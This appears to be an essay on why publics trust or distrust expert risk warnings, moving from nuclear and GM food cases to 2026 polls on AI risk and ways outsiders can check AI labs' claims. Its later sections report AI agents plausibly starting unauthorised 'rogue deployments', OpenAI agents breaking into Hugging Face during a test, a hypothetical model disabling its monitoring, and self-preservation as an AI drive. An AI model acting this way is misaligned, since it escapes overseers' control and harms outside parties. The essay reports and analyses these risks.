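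Many of these farms were close to Sellafield, a nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Some farmers remembered how secretive the authorities had been about the fire, and suspected that part of the contamination was older than Chernobyl. Officials answered that the mix of caesium isotopes matched Chernobyl's. Fresh fallout contains a good deal of caesium-134, which has a half-life of two years, while old fallout is nearly all caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years. Scientists later attributed about half of the caesium to earlier sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire, so the farmers were partly right.

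Wynne concluded that people's trust in experts depends on their relationships with them and on whether the experts respect their identity. Officials threatened the farmers' standing as specialists by ignoring what they knew. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Woolly thinking in the field*) doubted that social identity was needed to explain the case. A plainer explanation is that the farmers distrusted people who had given them bad advice and wouldn't listen. Wynne's interviews covered one district and took place after the trouble began, so they can't show how much of the distrust came from the officials' mistakes and how much from the way they treated the farmers.

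A remark quoted by Collins and Pinch (2014) in *The science of the lambs* favours the plainer explanation. A local representative of the National Farmers' Union said, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" The admission evidently raised his opinion of scientists without making them any more similar to sheep farmers.

Officials who knew no hill farmers gave worse advice as a result, so the farmers had good reason to distrust them. The same could happen with AI insiders, who may understand a model very well but know little about how a hospital or school would use it. A nurse who hears a lab describe her ward wrongly has good reason to doubt its claims about things she can't check.

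### Living beside a reactor

Most people who live near nuclear power plants view them much more favourably than the Cumbrian farmers viewed Sellafield. Bisconti Research has polled Americans living within 10 miles of a plant for the industry's trade association since 2005. In most of these polls, over 80 percent have favoured nuclear energy, compared with about two-thirds of Americans nationally in the company's mid-2010s polls.

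People who only imagine living near a nuclear plant are less supportive. In American polls, the share of people opposed to building one in their own neighbourhood rose from 45 percent in 1976 to 60 percent in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, and to 70 percent in May 1986, just after Chernobyl.

Jobs at the plant can't fully explain the high support in the Bisconti polls, because the polls leave out households with someone who works for the power company. But plants also pay local taxes and keep shops and schools open, so a teacher with no relative at the plant still benefits, and the polls can't remove the influence of those benefits. The polls also come from a trade association, which has reason to word its questions favorably.

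Self-selection could also produce the gap, since people who fear radiation may move away or never move in, but the effect would have to be strong. If a district started with two supporters for every opponent, the national ratio, half of the opponents would have to leave, with nobody replacing them, for support to reach 80 percent. Some of the selection probably happens before a plant is built, because companies prefer to build where the local council wants them.

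The remaining explanation is familiarity. Karen Parkhill and colleagues (2010) interviewed people living near two British nuclear stations and found that most treated the station as an ordinary part of the landscape. Some took comfort from knowing people who worked there. But their anxiety could return suddenly after an alarm or news of an accident elsewhere. When the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children within five miles of Three Mile Island to leave, about 144,000 people left, some from as far as 15 miles away, so familiarity had not given them much confidence in the advice that everyone else could stay.

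To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people from before a plant opens until years afterwards.

People who live near nuclear plants have short chains of ties to insiders, which most of the public lacks. Their goodwill toward the plants is consistent with the idea that knowing insiders builds trust. But a plant worker who says the reactor is safe also provides evidence by raising his children beside it when he could live 40 miles away. An AI researcher in San Francisco who believes that a model could kill everyone has nowhere safer to move to, so staying there isn't evidence of what the researcher believes.

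### Losing trust and gaining it

In 1993 the American psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He reasoned that events that destroy trust, such as accidents and lies, are specific and visible, while safe operation gives people nothing to notice. Bad news also carries more weight than good news, and people find its sources more believable. In his account, people who distrust an institution avoid it and assume the worst about its later actions, so they miss evidence that could change their minds.

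Slovic tested the idea by giving 103 students 45 invented news items about a nuclear plant in their community and asking how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news, such as a cover-up, affected trust far more than good news, such as a good safety record. The only good news that raised trust substantially was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

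The asymmetry may partly reflect what people already believed. Many of Slovic's students may have already disliked nuclear power and so found bad news about it easier to accept. In 2004 Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested this with GM food by asking 396 people in Britain to rate similar good and bad events. Bad events again had more effect overall, but people with firm opinions gave more weight to events that fitted those opinions. People without a firm opinion gave more weight to bad events.

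Trust and distrust can therefore both be stable. A committed supporter of a frontier lab may dismiss a scandal that a committed critic takes as final proof that the lab can't be trusted. Slovic's rule probably describes undecided people best, and many people may still be undecided about AI insiders, since few have met one.

In experiments that Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich published in 2001, people had more confidence in research that found a health danger than in research that found none. A nuclear company that reassures the public has to overcome this bias, whereas an AI insider who warns of danger benefits from it.

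### Britain's GM debate

Few British people had any tie to the companies that developed GM crops, but they had recent experience of official reassurance about food. For years ministers had told them that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" was safe, then in March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, refers to Britain's "tortuous history" of failures in scientific advice during that decade.

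In 2003 the British government paid for a national debate, *GM Nation?*, run by an independent board, before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. Over six weeks, people held about 675 meetings and returned about 37,000 feedback forms. Fifty-four percent of respondents said they never wanted GM crops in Britain, and 86 percent were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food. Ninety-three percent thought profit drove the technology more than the public interest did.

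Critics pointed out that the respondents were self-selected. People who go to public meetings about GM crops usually have strong feelings about them, and campaign groups encouraged their members to attend. Pidgeon and colleagues, who evaluated the debate, surveyed a representative sample of 1,363 people at about the same time. Thirty-six percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent did neither.

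If opponents made up 36 percent of the public but supplied 86 percent of the forms, they were about 11 times as likely as everyone else to fill one in. This is a rough measure of the self-selection, because the two questions differed, and the true ratio could be well above or below 11. Fewer than one adult in a thousand returned a form, so a small, motivated group could easily dominate the results.

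The organisers had foreseen the problem, so they also recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the subject. These people met in small groups, spent two weeks looking into GM crops for themselves and then met again. They began with milder views than the people who returned forms. By the second meeting they saw more possible benefits, such as new medicines, but were also more worried about the risks. The group was too small to represent the country.

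Self-selection therefore explains much of the outright opposition, but not all of the unease, most of which concerned the motives of companies and the government. A bioengineer might have explained gene transfer to her neighbours, and they could still have wondered who would profit from it. Većkalov and colleagues' articles made GM food feel closer and improved attitudes a little, but they did not address that question.

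### What carries over to AI

Doubts about profit motives and the harm done by false confidence carry over to AI most directly. Frontier labs sell the technology they warn about, just as biotechnology companies sold the seeds they vouched for. An insider who gives a date for a disaster, or promises that a model is safe, risks repeating the mistake of the three-week ban. The table compares the cases on the features that affect how far their lessons apply.

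| Feature | Vaccines | Nuclear power | GM food | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What insiders usually claim | It is safe, so take it | The plant is safe | The food is safe | Some warn, some reassure and some do both |
| What a listener is meant to do | Get an injection | Accept a plant, or obey a ban | Buy the food, or allow the crop | Mostly support or oppose a policy |
| Whether a listener can check | Partly, by watching how vaccinated people fare | Seldom, though the sheep farmers could | Hardly | Hardly, when the model is unreleased |
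| Whether ordinary people know an expert | Nearly everyone has met a doctor | People near plants often know a worker | Seldom | About 3 percent of Americans know an insider |

The vaccine trials are the strongest evidence, but they are the least comparable to AI. Getting vaccinated is one short act, and a person can see within days that she and her neighbours are fine. Someone who believes a warning about AI has no similar act available. She can support a law, but if no catastrophe follows, she won't know whether the law prevented it or the warning was wrong.

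Nobody could copy the Czech charts for AI either, because AI experts do not agree the way nine out of ten Czech doctors did. An honest chart of AI researchers' opinions would show a wide spread. It might calm people down, since the researchers University College London surveyed had very different worries from the extinction warnings in the headlines. Many AI insiders also own part of the company they are describing, whereas the Czech doctors had no shares in the vaccine makers.

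Slovic's citizens' board may be the most useful idea to borrow. The students needed to know that someone outside the company could stop it, but they did not need to know the board's members or resemble them. The 86 percent of Americans who want AI companies to meet independent safety standards want something similar, though a standard is weaker than the power to shut down a reactor.

Insiders in vaccines, nuclear power and genetically modified food mostly tried to reassure people, so a distrustful public ended up more worried than the experts. Many AI insiders warn about risks instead, so the same distrust can also leave people less worried.

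## What the public believes about AI risk, and whom it trusts

Polls from September 2026 suggest that distrust of AI companies didn't lead Americans to ignore insiders' warnings. Most Americans were worried about AI, including many who distrusted the people warning them.

### The September polls

The polls came during an unusual run of warnings. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned that month, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Landymore reported that Dario Amodei had published an essay urging the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed it.

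The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on an online poll of 2,064 American adults, which the London company Public First conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Seventeen percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent moderate. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore, so about 15 percent presumably had no opinion.

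In a Quinnipiac University poll later that month, 73 percent of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This sounds similar to the Politico result, but Quinnipiac asked about concern, and people can be concerned about something they think is very unlikely, as parents are about kidnapping. Politico asked how large the risk was, though "moderate" could mean one chance in fifty to one person and one in three to another.

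| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain (3,008 registered voters) | 29 May to 3 June | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% said it was likely |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune (2,064 adults) | 13 to 15 September | How large the risk is that AI could destroy humanity | 37% said significant or almost certain, and 63% said at least moderate |
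| Quinnipiac University Poll (adults nationwide) | Released 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% were very concerned, and 73% at least somewhat |

The share of worried Americans therefore runs from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending mostly on how much a person must believe to count as worried. Some of the difference between the first row and the others may come from a rise in worry over the summer, but the questions are too different to show how much.

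Other polls that month found similar unease. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64 percent of adults thought American AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC conducted that poll of 2,140 people from 24 to 28 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development without stopping it, and were optimistic about what AI could do for science.

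The public's fears differ from the insiders'. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of September's warnings were about AI escaping human control, so a listener could agree with an insider that AI might be catastrophic but have a different catastrophe in mind.

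Worry also varies by party, more on some questions than on others. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's. The two groups were equally likely to think destruction was almost certain. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

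### Leaders, parties and scientists

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45 percent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent had not much, 21 percent had some and 3 percent had a lot, while about 2 percent gave no answer. But many Americans have no opinion of individual leaders. When the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026) asked 1,801 people about Altman in January, 44 percent had no opinion. Of the other 1,000, 467 had a favourable view of him and 533 had an unfavourable one.

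Altman may have become better known by September, and some respondents will have had Musk or somebody else in mind. Even so, a large share of the public seems to distrust AI leaders as a group without having formed an opinion of the most prominent of them. Social distance may lead people who have no evidence about a particular executive to fall back on what they think of rich technology executives in general.

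Becoming better known would not necessarily help. In the same poll, only 18 percent of people had no opinion of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Among those who had an opinion, 60 percent viewed him unfavourably, compared with 53 percent for Altman. Zuckerberg has been in the public eye for much longer, and familiarity seems to have given people more reasons to dislike him.

Labow reported that 39 percent of adults trusted neither political party to handle AI well, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, asked Americans who should make decisions about advanced AI. Scientific organisations and regulators came first, and AI companies came fourth.

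In surveys from 2024 and 2025, researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania compared public views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. People rated AI scientists lowest, mainly because they doubted their prudence and thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. These views were less divided by party than views of climate scientists were. People doubted AI scientists' carefulness more than their knowledge, and people who think a group is careless may find it easy to believe that it has made something dangerous.

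Confidence in AI itself can change quickly for reasons that have little to do with social distance. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 percent for Democrats and 56 percent for Republicans, while the overall figure barely moved, at 46 percent. The two parties' social distance from AI insiders is unlikely to have changed that much, in opposite directions, in two years. Party loyalty is a likelier cause, since Trump has promoted AI as an economic priority and, as The Express Tribune noted, dismissed warnings about existential risk.

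### Experts worry less than the public

In surveys where AI experts and the public answered the same questions, the public has been more worried than the experts. We would expect the reverse if distance from AI made people complacent.

A 2024 Pew Research Center survey compared the general public with about 1,000 people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. Fifty-one percent of the public said they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 percent of the experts. Seventeen percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56 percent of the experts.

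But the experts were nearly as wary of companies as the public was. Fifty-five percent of them had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 59 percent of the public. The share was 60 percent among experts at universities and 39 percent among those at private companies. Working in the industry seems to reduce distrust, perhaps because company experts have seen more responsible behaviour or because they think well of their employers.

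*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a German study that helps explain the gap, compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 short scenarios, picked at random from a set of 71, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The scenarios described what AI might do in the next ten years, from creating many jobs to regarding humans as a threat.

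Experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky, more useful and better overall than the public did. When judging a scenario's overall value, the public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it a third as much. Roughly, the public would judge a scenario bad only if its risk rating were more than twice its benefit rating, and the experts only if it were more than three times. The two groups could therefore agree on a scenario's risk and benefit and still disagree about whether it was good.

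Better information could close only part of the gap between experts and the public. Even if an expert corrects a neighbour's estimate of a risk, the neighbour may still mind the risk more than the expert does. This difference in values may be reasonable on both sides, because experts' careers benefit from AI while many other people expect it to harm them.

Heavy users of AI are less pessimistic about its effects than people who haven't used it recently. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July. Of those who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, and 9 percent expected a positive one. Heavy users split evenly, at 29 percent each. People who dislike AI presumably avoid it, so using it may not have changed anyone's mind.

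The difference also depends on the subject. Heavy users were three times as likely as non-users to expect AI to improve education (44 percent against 14). But they were about as pessimistic as non-users about jobs, where 57 percent of heavy users and 58 percent of non-users expected a negative effect, and about privacy (69 and 68 percent). People can see how well a chatbot explains algebra by using it, but they learn very little that way about how AI will affect employment.

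Age does not fit this pattern, so daily use of AI is evidently not enough to make people comfortable with it. Thirty-seven percent of adults under 30 were heavy users, compared with 21 percent of people aged 65 and over, yet 47 percent of the younger group expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30 percent of the older group. Gallup (2026) also found that 47 percent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36 percent in 2025.

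This evidence counts against the idea that distance leaves the public complacent, but a major limitation is that the experts in both comparisons are mostly academics and conference speakers, and few are insiders. No poll seems to have asked frontier lab staff and the public the same question about extinction. If Coxon described former colleagues accurately, many insiders are more frightened than the average citizen, who is in turn more worried than the average AI academic. Distance could then still be keeping the public less afraid than insiders.

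### Why people believe leaders they distrust

In one Quinnipiac University Poll sample, 73 percent of Americans were concerned about human survival and 74 percent distrusted AI leaders, so at least 47 percent were both concerned and distrustful. If the two attitudes were unrelated, the share would be about 54 percent.

The most familiar explanation is that people believe warnings that go against the speaker's interest, even when they don't trust the speaker. The Politico poll gives this some support, since about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction genuinely believed it. But 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, so at least 13 percent of the sample saw a risk without accepting that the leaders were sincere, and their worry must have come from somewhere else. Respondents who thought the leaders were sincere may also have thought they were wrong.

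Since 2023, concern that AI will end humanity has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, it went from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. Both groups had the same warnings available to them, and a warning that goes against the speaker's own interests should persuade people of all politics. Conservatives may have seen a different motive in the warnings, such as a wish for regulation that would hold back smaller competitors, but that is a guess.

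Another explanation is that the warnings confirmed what people already feared. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late 2025 polls regularly found around 60 percent of people concerned about losing control of AI, which is not far below the September figures. Expectations about daily life had also become more pessimistic before September. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 55 percent of Americans said AI would do them more harm than good day to day, up 11 points from April 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). In September the figure was 53 percent, so that month's warnings had no visible effect on it.

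This explanation doesn't account for where people's earlier fears came from. Some came from films and some from insiders. AI researchers and executives signed the open letter of March 2023, and a short public statement that year compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a threat of extinction. Someone who "already feared" AI in 2026 may have been remembering an insider's warning from 2023.

The remaining explanation is that distrust itself makes the danger plausible. Suppose a man believes that technology executives would cut any corner for money. He would reject an executive's reassurance that the company's product is safe. But if the executive announces that the product might kill everyone, he can believe the warning without trusting the executive, because he would expect such a company to make a dangerous product.

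Several findings suggest a link between worry about AI and distrust of the people and institutions behind it. Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone, and they doubt that AI scientists are prudent. Trippenbach and colleagues noted that wealthier people tend to trust institutions and be optimistic about AI, while people on lower incomes are more distrustful and more worried. They suggest that the public sees AI as part of a system that already works against people without power. Political trends fit this pattern only partly. Democrats lost confidence in AI while liberals grew more worried. Republicans gained confidence, but conservatives' worry hardly fell.

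Belief in AI risk may also cause distrust of AI leaders. Anyone who accepts that Amodei thinks AI could kill billions, and who sees Anthropic build more powerful models anyway, has a good reason to distrust him. In a poll, "trust" covers both whether leaders tell the truth and whether they will behave well, so people can believe a leader's warnings about AI without trusting him to develop it safely.

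Distrust and earlier fear explain more of the evidence than the speaker's interest does, but all of that evidence is indirect. The pollsters could settle much of this with answers they already have. If distrust causes fear, concern should be higher among the 45 percent with no trust in AI leaders than among the 24 percent with at least some. If people are persuaded by leaders who seem sincere, perceived risk in the Politico poll should be much higher among those who think the leaders mean what they say than among those who don't.

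### Whether doom sells

Twenty-six percent of the Politico sample thought that AI leaders' warnings were marketing meant to make their products seem more powerful or important. The best argument for this view is that such warnings can attract investors and customers even if nobody is lying. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that AI is extremely expensive to build and that its business model is still speculative. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market listings worth about a trillion dollars. Investors who pay such prices have to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, as a technology that could end civilisation would have to be. Customers may likewise conclude that it can handle routine office work.

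Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that warnings can help sell AI, "intentional or not", and applies this to Coxon's resignation. Coxon wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," and Serazio doesn't claim that it was one. By this argument, though, a researcher who resigns to speak out may still raise the value of the company they left.

If warnings of doom are meant to advertise AI to the public, they are a poor advertisement, since more than half of Americans expect AI to do them more harm than good and nearly half of the Politico sample wanted to pause its development. Serazio also describes AI as deeply unpopular. The advertising argument is more plausible if the intended audience is investors, who may gain from a technology the public dreads as long as governments don't restrict it.

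That condition is a problem for the marketing theory, because the September warnings came with a request for restraint. A company that only wanted to look powerful could have boasted about its model without proposing an industry-wide slowdown. Altman endorsed Amodei's call, though in April he had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over how it presented Mythos, its cybersecurity model. A skeptic could answer that a joint slowdown suits the companies already in front. It would also be easy to propose if they expected it never to happen, so their next actions will be better evidence of their motives than the essay.

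The other reply is that a motive for making a claim is not evidence against it. A locksmith profits from warning people about burglars, but the risk of burglary is still real. Serazio accepts that AI risks can be both real and profitable. People who hold the marketing theory have reason to look for evidence from someone with no stake in selling AI, but they needn't conclude that the danger is small. Some of the 26 percent may also be making a sensible guess about chief executives and applying it to researchers.

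### Experiments on warnings

Polls record what people believe after years of news, gossip and films. Experiments can isolate what one message does.

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them much more throughout. The results are strong evidence against critics' fear that extinction warnings would distract the public from present problems, at least over the length of a survey.

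Participants became more concerned after seeing headlines, even though no acquaintance vouched for the claims. The experiments varied the message but not who delivered it, so they can't show whether a warning from someone familiar would have raised concern more.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people to see which warnings might lead people to demand action. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

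They offer three reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, and defend themselves by dismissing the message. People underestimate how fast exponential growth is, so a story in which AI improves itself within a few years feels unrealistic. And people remember and care about information they can connect with their own lives, which is hard to do with a machine takeover. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the famous statements of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news stories about Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

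The 1983 American television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear attack on Kansas, is an obvious counterexample because it moved the public with a story of mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was already familiar to viewers, who knew about Hiroshima and had in many cases lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

The September polls suggest that the avoidance of death is a weaker barrier than Trippenbach and colleagues thought. They wrote in 2025 that both experts and the public considered catastrophe from AI unlikely. Less than a year later, 37 percent of the Politico sample called the risk of destruction significant or almost certain. By then, what the Quinnipiac University Poll release called "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" had appeared, so people could connect an abstract fear to real events. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi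 also count against the idea that people simply shut out talk of catastrophe. But Trippenbach and colleagues were measuring the will to act, and they still seem right about that, since few of the voters who thought extinction likely in Jain's poll ranked AI among their main concerns.

Social distance can affect the speaker as well as the listener. Most people who work on AI safety took it up because warnings of mortal danger moved them, so they expect the same warnings to move everyone else. Trippenbach and colleagues think such people are unusual in being able to face the subject and keep working. If insiders' friends are mostly other insiders, nobody close to them will correct the mistake. Better-liked messengers wouldn't fix this, because the problem is the choice of message.

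The Harvard talk is the closest thing to a test of an argument made in person. The average estimate rose by 6 percentage points, but only 29 of the 89 people raised theirs, so those 29 must have raised them by about 18 points or more on average. Most of the audience didn't change their estimates. People with little prior familiarity with the subject were the most likely to raise theirs, and 60 percent of them did.

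People who choose to attend such a talk may be easier to persuade than other newcomers, and the study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Attendees gave their second estimate straight afterwards, when the argument was fresher in their minds than the objections to it, and nobody asked them again a month later. Even if the whole effect is real, it may not extend to most Americans, who are socially much further from AI insiders than a Harvard audience is.

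### Whether it matters who the messengers are

People who want AI warnings to reach a wider public often recommend finding messengers who look and sound more like that public. Some contributors to online AI safety forums argue instead that the messengers' demographics may matter little. The experiment with invented experts described earlier partly supports them, because an expert's experience mattered far more than any single similarity between expert and participant.

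Trippenbach and colleagues drew on surveys conducted in five countries in June 2025, which found that women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned than others about AI's negative effects. Wealthy men were the most optimistic, although the best-known people warning about AI are rich men. This pattern is also evidence against the idea that people believe only speakers like themselves.

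But the people who warn about AI on television often also promise that it will cure diseases and make everyone richer. Women and poorer people may have discounted those promises, which would also leave them more worried. Distance from the speaker would then matter a great deal, but mostly by making the good news less convincing. That is consistent with the questionnaire studies in which people who felt socially distant from scientists were more likely to reject reassurance about genetically modified food, but no more likely to reject climate warnings.

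The experiment proposed earlier, in which the same insider warns some people and reassures others, could test this if it also varied the speaker's sex, accent and apparent wealth. If social distance mostly reduces belief in good news, viewers who have little in common with the speaker should discount the reassurance more than the warning.

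## How outsiders can check what AI companies say

Ideally, people who doubt an AI company's claims could check its evidence, but hardly anyone outside the labs can do that for the newest models. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out that the big labs work with models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data on future models months ahead. Insiders are therefore often describing things the public hasn't seen.

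The philosopher John Hardwig analysed this kind of reliance in his 1985 paper "Epistemic Dependence". Suppose a pathologist has good evidence that a lump is harmless, but the patient can't interpret the slides herself. Hardwig argued that it is still rational for her to believe the pathologist, because she has good reason to think that the pathologist has good reasons. He added that people who insist on working everything out for themselves often end up with worse beliefs. Scientists depend on one another too. Hardwig cited a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the result alone.

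This argument doesn't help a layperson work out which expert has good reasons. In 2001, the American philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with them. All five work less well when a few companies employ most of the experts.

### Judging the arguments

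In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument, which relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the risk, because the sample was too small and the questions too crude. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

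METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested the same, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. A careful reader who spotted the flaws in the report but knew nothing else could therefore have come to the wrong conclusion.

Goldman suggested that novices who can't follow an argument can still check whether each side answers the other's objections. That only helps if someone knows enough to object. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what its evaluators had seen for an earlier review: five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A university lecturer who wanted to raise an objection would not have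 had access to this material.

### How much agreement is worth

After Jacob Coxon's public warning, Anthropic's alignment-science lead agreed that AI could kill everyone. VandeHei and Allen reported that he put the chance at over 10 percent in the next decade. Two warnings are better evidence than one, but these two people had the same employer, probably read many of the same internal documents and may have persuaded each other.

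Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose that n people each estimate a risk, that their errors are typically the same size, and that r measures how far the errors move together. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same mistake. The average of the n estimates is as accurate as the average from this many fully independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten people with a correlation of r = 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent people (10 / 5.5). The table shows that adding more people soon helps very little.

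| Number of people who agree | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 | Worth if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If the average correlation between people's judgments is r, they count as at most 1/r independent voices, however many of them speak. If r were 0.5 among insiders, all 20,900 of them would count as about two.

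Nobody has measured r for AI insiders, but it is probably well above zero, because they work for a few companies in a few cities, move between those companies, and socialize with one another. Hearing from several labs helps a little. If five of the ten worked at one lab and five at another, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5 within each lab but only 0.2 between labs, the ten would count as 2.5 independent voices instead of 1.8.

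An eleventh insider adds less than a fiftieth of a voice to the ten in the example, while an equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to the insiders' adds a whole one. Even an outsider whose errors were typically eight times as large would add about as much as the eleventh insider, if listeners gave the outsider's estimate suitably little weight.

The formula can discount agreement among insiders too heavily. Goldman was concerned with followers who would agree with a leader whether or not the leader was right, and their agreement adds no evidence. A colleague who has read the same test results and would have objected to a bad interpretation does add some. Insiders who agree because they share evidence can also be right. If ten of them saw a model disable its monitoring, they are probably right that it did, although the tenth tells us little that the first did not.

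### Credentials, interests and track record

Credentials are easy to look up, but they may show knowledge of the wrong subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, published papers or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry, so few are likely to have been insiders. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent thought that people generally overstated those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

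Field found that experts broadly either saw AI as a tool that people could control and switch off or expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The experts who worried least also knew least about basic ideas in AI safety research. A third of the sample had either never heard of the alignment problem (the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or knew only its name.

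Sixty-three percent of the experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field's summary gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't fit, because the other 37 percent knew at least a little about it. Either way, most of the experts were unfamiliar with a central argument in the debate.

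This doesn't show that ignorance causes complacency, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and people who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Safety researchers were also slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts than the others. A novice comparing a worried expert with a calm one may find that each has credentials the other lacks.

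Only one in ten of the people Field emailed replied to the survey. No more than about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those had been through the same fellowship in Cambridge, England, where Field was based. They strongly rejected the idea that people overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.3 for academics. But because most of them came from one programme, their answers are much weaker evidence than those of ten independent people would be.

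Checking experts' interests is the easiest of Goldman's tests for a novice to apply, and the September polls suggest that many people do. It works best when some experts have no stake, because the novice can listen to them instead. With unreleased models, nearly everyone who has seen the evidence works for the company and may own part of it, so a reader who ignored everyone with a stake would have almost nobody left to listen to.

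Goldman used eclipses to show how laypeople can check an expert's track record. They can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but they can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. Claims that a catastrophe is unlikely are much harder to check this way. Suppose a lab puts the risk of a model causing a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a critic puts it at 5 percent. If no catastrophe happens, the lab's estimate becomes only 1.05 times more credible relative to the critic's, because both considered a catastrophe unlikely.

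Predictions of smaller incidents are more useful. In spring 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* judged that AI agents inside the labs could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) and predicted that these would become harder to stop. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. This counts in METR's favour, though one correct prediction is not much of a track record. The public could check the prediction only because the agents attacked another company. If an incident stays inside a lab, outsiders learn of it only if the lab tells them.

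### From an internal estimate to a headline

A claim Anthropic made in the summer of 2026 shows how much of what a lab measures can fail to reach the public. The company wanted to know how much AI was speeding up its own research, which matters for safety because a lab whose models help build their successors could advance faster than anyone can check its work.

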